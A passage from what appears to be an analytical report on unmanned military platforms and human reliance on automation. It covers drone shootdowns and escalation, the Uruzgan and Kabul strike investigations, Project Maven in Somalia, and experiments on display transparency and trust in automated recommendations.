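| Sending the aircraft | 70% | 38% | 52% | probably 10% |
| Shooting down the rival's | 71% | 58% | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliating for a loss | 23% | 67% | 23% | 64% |
| The three multiplied | 11% | 15% | 9% | 3% |

The last row treats approval as the chance that a government would act, and assumes that both countries think alike. Neither assumption holds for real governments, but the calculation shows how the two arguments interact. With the headline figures, a shootdown is more than twice as likely when drones are available (50% against 22%), yet retaliation is slightly less likely. With the American public's figures, retaliation is about three times as likely with drones, because the public would rarely support sending a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore calm a dispute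 if a country would have sent pilots anyway, but worsen it if the country would have stayed out.

A rival may also be more willing to retaliate for a lost drone. Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to do so, and their responses to crewed and uncrewed losses did not differ significantly.

### The Global Hawk in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. U.S. Central Command (2019) said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump said that day that a person aboard "would have made a big, big difference", according to a White House transcript. He then called off strikes on three sites because a general had estimated 150 deaths, which Trump said he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. When a reporter asked whether 10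 to 15 deaths would have changed his decision, Trump replied that any number was a lot when Iran had shot down something unmanned (Iran Watch, *Remarks by President Trump Before Marine One Departure (Excerpts)*, 2019). The United States responded with sanctions and a cyberattack instead of the strikes.

These statements are unusually direct evidence for the restraint argument, but Trump was also defending a disputed decision in public, and he may have had other reasons for it. Fortune (2019) described him as long opposed to being drawn into a Middle Eastern war. According to The Iran Primer, a reference site from the United States Institute of Peace, Vice President Pence said that Trump also doubted whether Iran's top leaders had authorised the attack. Either consideration might have held him back even if Iran had shot down a crewed aircraft. The lack of a crew also did not rule out force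 from the start, since by Trump's account he stopped the strikes ten minutes before they were due. None of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams went that far, but their Predator was worth a small fraction of the $130 million Global Hawk.

Iran may also have distinguished between crewed and unmanned aircraft. An Iranian general said that his forces could have shot down an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard but chose not to. Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019), in *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane*, quote a US official who confirmed that a P-8 was in the area, though in international airspace. According to the US Navy, a P-8 usually has a crew of nine. The plane's presence is well supported, but the only evidence that Iran spared the crew is its own claim. If the claim is true, the incident fits both arguments, because the lack of a crew on the unmanned aircraft would have made Iran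 readier to fire and the United States slower to retaliate.

### The Black Sea collision in 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea. One fighter hit the drone's propeller, and US forces had to bring the drone down in the water. It was the first physical contact between the two militaries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023). National Review reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, declined to call the incident an act of war. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said US flights would continue.

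The drone flights did continue, but farther from Crimea. In *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision* (Liebermann and Sciutto, 2023), an official said the new routes were partly meant "to avoid being too provocative". The change also limited intelligence gathering, according to ABC17 News' *New US drone routes over Black Sea 'definitely limit' intelligence gathering*, so a commander would have had less information about the area the drones had left.

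The officials attributed the routes to the danger of a direct conflict with Russia. That danger could explain American restraint even if the lack of a crew played no part, so the case is weaker evidence than Trump's remarks that having no crew aboard affects decisions. The case also shows that an unmanned aircraft protects only one side's crew. Defense One (2023) reported that US officials believed the collision had damaged the Russian jet, which landed safely. If its pilot had died, Russia would have had to decide how to respond.

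### Other losses, and the war with Iran

A comparison from 2015 leaves fewer alternative explanations because it involves the same two countries a month apart. In October Turkey shot down a drone, presumed to be Russian, that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. In November Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia's milder response to the loss of the drone matches Lin-Greenberg's theory, although Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which it could not do with a pilot.

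Countries have reacted differently to drones over their own territory. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then attacked 12 related targets in Syria, losing a crewed aircraft at the end of the mission, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. During 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that crossed their borders. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Estonia then expelled a Russian diplomat. Sending a drone instead of a crewed aircraft may therefore make an incursion less serious but more likely to draw fire.

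The war with Iran provides the largest recent set of losses. Iran shot down 30 US Reaper drones between the start of the war and 8 July, according to a US official cited in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). At the last batch's price of $16 million each, they are worth about $480 million, and the manufacturer has closed the production line. US forces nevertheless kept sending Reapers, and in November Sputnik's *IRGC Shoots Down US MQ-9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relayed an Iranian claim of another shootdown. By contrast, the loss of a crewed F-15 in April led to a rescue operation that took two days to recover the second of its two crew members. Iranian fire hit an A-10 supporting the rescuers, and its pilot had to eject over Kuwait.

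When the United States bombed Iran again on 8 July, Central Command cited attacks on commercial shipping and civilian crews. This is consistent with the idea that drone losses matter less than danger to people, but the United States was in an open war and had many reasons to strike, and its public justification need not have listed them all. US forces also say they used lethal force in September to protect an uncrewed vessel, the Saildrone.

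### Trusting a platform near an adversary

The calculation for the middle vessel was based on a loss of only 2 units from blocking a harmless boat. That is realistic only if the vessel holds its position. If it suddenly turned towards the boat, it could ram the fishermen or make them think it was attacking. Suppose such a mistake adds a loss of 100 units. For a commander who expects it once in a hundred attempts, the expected loss from blocking a harmless boat rises to 3 units, and blocking is worthwhile if p is above about 6%. For a commander who expects it once in five attempts, the expected loss is 22 units, and p must be above about 32%. If p is 27%, the first commander sends the vessel and the second does not, although both have the same alert and neither has a crew to lose.

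To put an unmanned vessel in a boat's path to protect a tanker, a commander has to trust how the vessel moves, and its record of labelling boats does little to justify that trust. A commander who trusts it too much could send it too close, while one who doubts it without good reason could leave the tanker unprotected. Low visibility made unmanned vessels seem less provocative to players in the NATO wargame, but this vessel would lose that advantage because it is meant to be seen.

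Evidence that trust affects such placements is indirect. In the CNAS survey, people with a positive view of robotics were much more likely to support sending drones into contested airspace, while professional experience with drones made no difference. A favourable attitude might therefore influence support more than knowledge of how drones behave. In *US Public Support for Drones*, Macdonald and Schneider found a similar problem in a November 2015 survey of about 2,000 Americans, most of whom wrongly believed that the drones of the time survived better than crewed aircraft in high-threat areas. When a strike would endanger aircrew, respondents were six times as likely to choose an unmanned strike as a crewed one, but even someone who expected to lose the drone could reasonably make that choice.

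Neither survey varied how predictably a drone behaved, and in Lin-Greenberg's experiments the aircraft was already lost when participants made their choice. To test the effect of trust directly, researchers could give commanders the same crisis and the same vessel, vary only its record of keeping its distance from other boats, and ask how close they would send it. Such a test becomes more useful as vessels become more autonomous. If a remotely controlled vessel turns towards a boat, the commander can ask its operator why and have it turn back, but the operator may not have expected a turn made by software.

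## Errors in real operations, and the orders and training that followed

When a commander acts on a drone's report and civilians are killed by mistake, investigators can question the people who handled the report and read their messages, which may reveal doubts that never reached the commander. US generals led such investigations after strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021. The generals' main findings concerned how people interpreted and relayed drone video, and they did not blame faults in the drones.

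### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops were in the Afghan village of Khod. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving some miles away. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on a Predator drone crew at a base near Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

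Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the Predator drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat window. The drone's crew read the chat, watched the same video and spoke by radio to the air controller who supported the commander. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the investigation's transcripts and interviews, traces how the wording changed between the chat and the radio.

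| Time | What the screeners typed | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible rifle |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two children, near an SUV | Two possible children |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Potential use of human shields |

The screeners had been sure about the children but unsure about the rifle. The crew radioed both as "possible", so the controller heard the same degree of doubt about each. The pilot later told Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, that the crew said "possible" when they were not sure of something a screener had reported. This cautious wording hid a disagreement. The controller would have learned more from hearing that the screeners saw two children and the crew saw none.

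The report about human shields had even less evidence to support it. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup and radioed their interpretation without consulting the screeners. They may have misread the same event that the screeners described as a man helping a child.

The crew also took ordinary behaviour as a sign of hostility. When they saw no weapons on the men in the pickup, the pilot said that the men were hiding them under their clothes. But if seeing a rifle is evidence that a man is a fighter, looking for one and not finding it must be at least slight evidence that he is not. A crew that counts both against him will grow more certain that he is a fighter the longer they watch, whoever he is. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did. Devout civilians pray at dawn too, so the prayer was almost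 no evidence that the passengers were Taliban.

The commander was also concerned because intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack, and Afghan soldiers told the team that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. But none of this information came from anyone who could see who was in the vehicles. The messages may have been accurate about insurgents somewhere else.

A command post in Kandahar had the Predator's video on a giant screen and could have questioned the crew's account. The officer in charge of its log that night had been in the post for three weeks, and the senior officers were asleep. At 05:36 the log recorded that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. Two minutes earlier, the screeners had reported one possible weapon on one man. The entry may also have drawn on earlier sightings. Nobody added to the log for the next two hours.

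The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The commander asked for an "AirTIC", an informal term for sending aircraft as a precaution. Further along the chain it became a "TIC", short for "troops in contact", which means soldiers are already exchanging fire. The helicopter crews rushed to take off. Soon afterwards, their lieutenant radioed that they were responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

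The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles, and stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. They killed up to 23 people and injured 12. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

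The commander had waited for hours before the attack. McHale praised this patience but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted", in a passage the Los Angeles Times quotes. The commander trusted the crew more than their reporting deserved, but he could not see the scene himself to check what they told him. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The US Air Force (2010) said air and ground units shared the failures, which included problems with communication and experience.

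### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said in a briefing that in 36 hours his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and at 8:52 a white Corolla arrived there.

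The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based aid group. Over the next eight hours he picked up his employer's laptop, drove colleagues around and loaded containers of water to take home. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, draws on 66 pages of Central Command's investigation that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Analysts took a package for explosives because of its size and how carefully he loaded it, and they thought his "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance.

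Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the laptop bag worried them because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a second investigation and called this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting an existing belief. He thought the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had wrongly connected it to this car and a particular house. Militants did fire rockets at the airport the next day from near the suspect compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota.

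Eight hours of good video can strengthen a false belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the car's first stop there was a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that it carried attackers. Analysts then saw five ambiguous acts, such as loading a box. If an attacker was really 1.1 times as likely as an aid worker to do each of these, all five together raised the probability to 15%. If the analysts thought an attacker was twice as likely to do each, they would have put the probability at 78%. Better cameras would not have corrected this, because the analysts overestimated how much each act proved.

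At 4:51 the car backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. According to Khan, one interviewee told investigators that new intelligence indicated the attack had been postponed until the following day, but the team feared losing the car. The strike's planners believed the area was clear of civilians and reported two adult men at the scene. At 4:53 a Reaper fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

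A CIA drone was also following the car, and the Times confirmed that the drone had observed children moments before impact. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites reports that the CIA's analysts were in a different place from the team that ordered the strike, and that their information did not arrive in time. The military's support teams could send context to the strike team only through a secure chat. Said found that careful study of the footage showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

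Doubt also disappeared after the strike. Within 20 minutes, officials learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties, and within three hours analysts had concluded that three children were dead. An officer told two of the top US commanders in Afghanistan. Yet Central Command said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, though it was assessing the possibility. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it "righteous". McKenzie said he too had been confident that the strike had prevented an attack.

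The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of the law of war. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022), a study of the Uruzgan strike, criticises the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable whenever the use of force was lawful. The Kabul findings support part of that criticism. The test in a legal review is whether people's beliefs were reasonable given what they knew, so a strike can pass even when someone else had information on their screen that would have stopped it.

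### Project Maven in Somalia

Humans interpreted the video in Uruzgan and Kabul. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, introduced software to help interpret such video. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, the programme trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. US forces began using the models at a Somali airbase in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis on 18 November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

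Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
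| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If strikes had continued to kill an average of 0.39 civilians each, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but this part of the increase is less certain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 32 in 153, and if the underlying risk had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

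Maven could have contributed to both changes. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them, and more attacks would kill more civilians even if the software made no more mistakes than people did. But the US government had also changed its rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the designation. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

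Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes without AI. Their effects are hard to separate from Maven's because the looser rules already applied in the nine months before it arrived. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would partly solve this problem. The way strikes were recorded may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so two organisations may have covered the second period.

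To learn how Maven affected strikes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that firm conclusions are nearly impossible without this information. Its absence also weakens claims that Maven made strikes safer. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny.

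Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. While most of their surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never published the results of a second review.

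If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. Shabibi's reporting does not indicate whether software or a person made that judgement. A better detector would have found the same vehicle. Katrina Manson reports in her book on the programme that Maven's first models detected less than 30% of what they should have in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those early figures measure how often the software missed objects, which is a different problem from misjudging a vehicle it had detected.

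### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, in February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children younger than 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

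The site's history suggests that somebody may have aimed at the building because an old record still listed it as part of the base. Software could have repeated that error or made a different one, and so could an analyst with a recent photograph. The satellite images don't show which of these happened, or whether a drone or another unmanned sensor observed the school before the missile struck. On this evidence, the role of both AI and unmanned sensors is unknown.

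US forces used AI to help find some of the roughly 1,000 targets they struck that day, but that is weak evidence about how they chose the building in Minab. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, which is an informed opinion about a risk but doesn't establish what happened there. The target's record could settle the question if it included the date of the last image, the person or software that proposed the building, and any checks made before the launch.

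### How the Army and Navy set reliance

Even before a report arrives, doctrine and training influence how far people will rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis combat system, both of which can defend against aircraft and missiles. It describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human.

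In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. A Navy crew using the Aegis combat system had made a different error in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

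A general order to be more sceptical of machines would have been right for the Patriot crews, who needed to question their software more, but wrong for the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to believe theirs. The three shootdowns happened under different conditions, so they can't show which service's approach is safer. They do show that a navy can't eliminate mistakes by leaving the decision to a human.

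### Required human judgment

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, now under revision, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may need a human to switch it on and watch it, whereas a strike on a house may need someone to examine the evidence and approve that particular target.

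The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the vessels in the strait, and international rules may have a similar gap. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that the treaty would not cover systems such as Maven, because the UN definition includes only single systems that both select and strike a target.

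There is little evidence that requiring human judgment prevents errors by itself. People watched the video and approved the attacks in both Uruzgan and Kabul. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A person can correct a report only if they have relevant information, enough time and the authority to refuse. A more useful rule would specify these. For example, it could require the commander to hear from the analysts who searched for civilians, including any who disagreed, before a strike.

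### Limits on delegated tasks

Another remedy is to restrict what the commander delegates. The frigate's commander could let software detect boats and report their speed, but require a person to judge the intent of a boat's crew. Commanders could also limit what they delegate to people. In Uruzgan, an order to relay the screeners' words unchanged, and to add any disagreement separately, would have let the commander hear that there were two children. The Uruzgan investigation also led to standard terminology for use under stress. A standard meaning for "possible" might have helped, provided that the drone crew was not allowed to apply the word to somebody else's observation.

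Direct evidence from military operations is lacking. The closest support is the tentative finding by Onnasch and colleagues that people coped worse with failures when automation also helped to choose an action. Evidence from ordinary cars also suggests that people ignore limits on machines. Tesla's driver-assistance software requires constant human supervision. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla added more alerts to two million cars, but regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

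A naval order that "operators must check every label" could fail for the same reason, especially after a month of correct labels. A limit built into the software is harder to ignore. The frigate's display could leave the "suspect" label off until someone has opened the video. But people might open the video without watching it, so the navy would have to measure whether they were catching wrong labels.

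### Tests in realistic conditions

Realistic tests help commanders to know which reports need checking, and the Pentagon's directive requires them for the weapons it covers. But a test must include the conditions in which people will use the platform, and that takes a lot of trials. Suppose a navy wants to be 95% confident that the vessels' software labels at least 95 boats in 100 correctly. If the software labels every test boat correctly, the navy needs 59 of them:

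0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

Software with exactly 95% accuracy would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake. The navy would need another 59 trials for dusk, and more for fog or a heavy swell. To show 99% accuracy in one condition, the navy would need 299 trials without a mistake. These numbers apply only if each trial is independent, so filming one fishing boat 59 times would not be enough. Hostile and harmless boats also need separate tests, because software could score high overall and still miss many attackers.

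Testing clearly finds faults. Developers need to measure things like Maven's early accuracy in new terrain before a commander relies on their software. It is less certain that test results change what commanders do. No study described here gave realistic test results to one group of commanders and none to another, then compared how well each group judged when to rely on a platform. Such a study should count correct reports that commanders rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, since a bad test result could make them ignore good advice.

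### Training with failures

After Uruzgan, McChrystal approved harder training scenarios, case studies and a mobile team to train command posts in the field, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan. The Kabul investigators recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a review of how teams check for civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on cognitive bias, which it was still developing the following January, according to Khan.

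None of these sources measures whether the training reduced mistakes. The Kabul strike came eleven years after the Uruzgan reforms, and again some analysts had seen children but the people ordering the strike did not know about them. This one failure doesn't show that the reforms did nothing, because nobody knows how many similar strikes they prevented. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong AI advice isn't clear evidence for training either, since the cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft.

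A laboratory experiment provides firmer evidence for one kind of training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced software failures during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. But the training did not eliminate the problem, and the experiment did not test soldiers under attack.

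A naval exercise could use the same idea. The trainers might freeze the northern vessel's video without telling the frigate's crew, leaving the vessel's symbol on the display, to see whether anyone noticed that the entrance was no longer being watched. In another exercise, the vessel could label a fishing boat "suspect" while its video showed the boat's crew hauling nets. The operators and the commander should train together, because the errors in Uruzgan and Kabul arose partly from communication between teams.

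Frequent failures during exercises could teach the crew to give up on a good system after one mistake, as many of the Australian trainee officers gave up on their unreliable labels. Exercises should therefore include many correct reports too. Trainers could then record how often the crew rejected bad reports and accepted good ones.

Trainers could also counter confirmation bias by asking people what they would expect to see if they were wrong. In Kabul, the team could have assigned someone to list how an aid worker's day would differ from an attacker's. Picking up colleagues, carrying a laptop and loading containers would have fitted both. The exercise might have shown the team how little the eight hours of video proved, although they would still have had to explain the car's stop at the suspect compound.

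### Meaningful human command

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve each action. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes that commanders make more of these decisions in advance, through an "advance control directive". Before a mission, the commander would deliberate and authorise what an autonomous system may do in specified circumstances. Devitt bases the idea on medical directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

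A directive might allow the middle vessel to approach and film any boat without identification. It could block a boat's path only in daylight and would have to stay at least 100 metres away. If it lost its link, it would have to stop and wait. The commander would still answer for these choices, and would have had time to consult the operators, lawyers and test results before making them.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody can foresee every situation. If the directive doesn't cover a boat that breaks down in front of the tanker, the vessel could treat the boat's crew as attackers. The more cases the commander tries to cover, the harder the directive becomes to understand and test. A commander might also approve a long document prepared by the staff without reading it closely, so the hurried approval would just happen earlier. Devitt argues for the idea by analogy and does not report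 a trial. A first trial could compare commanders who wrote such directives with others who made decisions during the same simulated mission, and include a few events that neither group had planned for.

### The time that checks take

The main objection to all these checks is that they take time in combat. Someone who waits for a second opinion may lose a target or let an attack through, and in missile defence this can happen after a delay of a few seconds. Enemies can also exploit a rule that makes every commander wait.

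Commanders have to weigh the harm from a delay against the mistakes that a check prevents. Of 100 boats that the software flags in daylight, 27 are hostile and 73 are harmless. Boarding all of them would mean 73 needless boardings, a loss of 730 units at the earlier figure of 10 each. If a two-minute look at the video cleared 80% of the harmless boats but also wrongly cleared 5% of the hostile ones, about 15 needless boardings would remain. Those boardings would add up to a loss of 146 units, and successful attacks by the wrongly cleared boats would add another 135. The check would therefore reduce the total loss by about 449 units. The delay would cancel this reduction only if it let more than about one in six of the other hostile boats reach the tanker.

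Whether a commander should check the video before acting depends on the planned response. If sending a camera to a harmless boat does only 1 unit of harm, checking first would do more harm by mistakenly clearing attackers than it would prevent by avoiding needless trips, so the commander should send the camera. Firing on a harmless boat does far more harm than boarding it, so a longer check is justified before firing. A navy could set different checks for different responses and shorten them when an attack is close.

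Lack of time does not explain the errors in Uruzgan well. The drone crew followed the vehicles for three and a half hours, and the people who could have questioned the crew's account were watching the same video or asleep. McKenzie said the Kabul strike was not rushed, but also that the threat left no time to establish the pattern of life around the target. The team had eight hours to question its beliefs about the car, but only two minutes between the car's arrival in the courtyard and the strike. A check for children in the courtyard could not have begun before the car arrived, and Said found the child only by studying the footage afterwards, without the pressure of the moment. To check properly, the team would have had to risk letting the car drive away.

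## How command displays can support well-placed trust

A check takes less time when the display already shows the answer. If the symbol for the suspect boat showed which vessel had filmed it and when, the frigate's commander would not have to telephone ashore to find out. An operator and a commander need different things from a display. The operator has to know what one vessel is doing and will do next, to stop it from turning the wrong way. The commander rarely controls a vessel, but has to know how far to believe a picture that combines reports from all three vessels, including the places where it shows nothing.

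### Three levels of transparency

Designers often start from the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to describe what an operator should be able to learn about an intelligent machine.

| Level | What the display shows | Example from the middle vessel |
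|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed actions | Moving closer to film a small boat |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it works within | The boat left the fishing grounds and sends no identification; the vessel must stay 100 metres away |
| 3 | The results it expects, and how uncertain they are | Clear view in three minutes, unless the swell gets worse |

These levels don't depend on each other as Endsley's do. In Endsley's model, operators must notice a boat before they can understand what it is doing. Here, an operator in a hurry may manage with the unmanned vessel's proposed action and its likely result, without reading the reasons.

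Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept correct advice and override wrong advice more often. They do not expect it to increase trust, and a display that reveals a machine's weaknesses should lower it. They also recognize that a person may rightly override wrong advice but then make a different mistake. For example, the commander might correctly doubt that the boat is an attacker, but assume it is fishing and fail to see that its engine has died and it is drifting into the tanker's path.

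More information also gives operators more to read. Chen and colleagues suggest that software could save them some work by calculating figures such as the chance of success, although operators would then have to trust that calculation too.

The model describes one machine and the person supervising it, so it covers only part of what the commander needs. The operator's screen could show all three levels while the fusion software sent the frigate only a label and a position. The commander needs the reasons and the uncertainty behind each symbol, whichever machine or person supplied them.

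### Tests with two vehicles and a recommendation

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested the model in several experiments using much the same task. Participants see two unmanned vehicles on a map and choose the better one for a mission. They compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain along the route. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, but sometimes fails to account for a condition or miscalculates its effect.

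The low-transparency display shows how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display adds bar charts of the scores the Recommender calculated, with a symbol for each condition it considered. A careful participant can compare these with the map and find the mistake.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

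| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 14% | 9% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With high transparency, the students rejected correct advice less often and decided faster, despite having more to look at. But they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. At these rates, they would make about 82.5 correct choices per 100 missions with low transparency and 86.5 with high. They had already been right about 83% of the time in practice missions without the Recommender. The comparison is rough, because people improve with practice, but it suggests that the Recommender helped little unless people could see its reasoning.

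The Recommender was equally accurate in both conditions, so the rise in trust isn't evidence of better calibration. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2017 paper on two earlier experiments, also reports that trust rose with transparency, but it rose no further when the display added information about uncertainty. That could be a good result, because an accurate statement of uncertainty gives people no reason to trust a machine more.

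Transparency may help least when a machine is usually right. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), 193 people worked with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People using the less reliable version tended to reject too much correct advice, and a more detailed display eliminated this tendency. The more detailed display did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the 90% version, even though every participant had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable machine less closely, so they may miss an error that is visible on the screen.

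Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this task, including two new ones. Overall, higher transparency made people more likely to accept correct advice, quicker to decide and less burdened. It also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but no better at rejecting its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and distinguish it less well from the correct advice. An explanation can apparently make bad advice more persuasive. Displaying reasons therefore looks promising as a remedy for algorithm aversion but doubtful for automation bias.

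The participants' task was also easier than the commander's in two ways. With only two vehicles, anyone who rejected the wrong one automatically chose the right one, so nobody could make the second mistake that Chen and colleagues describe. The information needed to check the advice was also on the same screen, whereas the frigate's commander has only a symbol and would have to ask for the rest. Tasks like the participants' are common in this field of research. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, includes six studies, 35% of its total, in which participants responded to a machine's proposals, such as plans for defending a base or keeping aircraft apart.

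### Stated confidence

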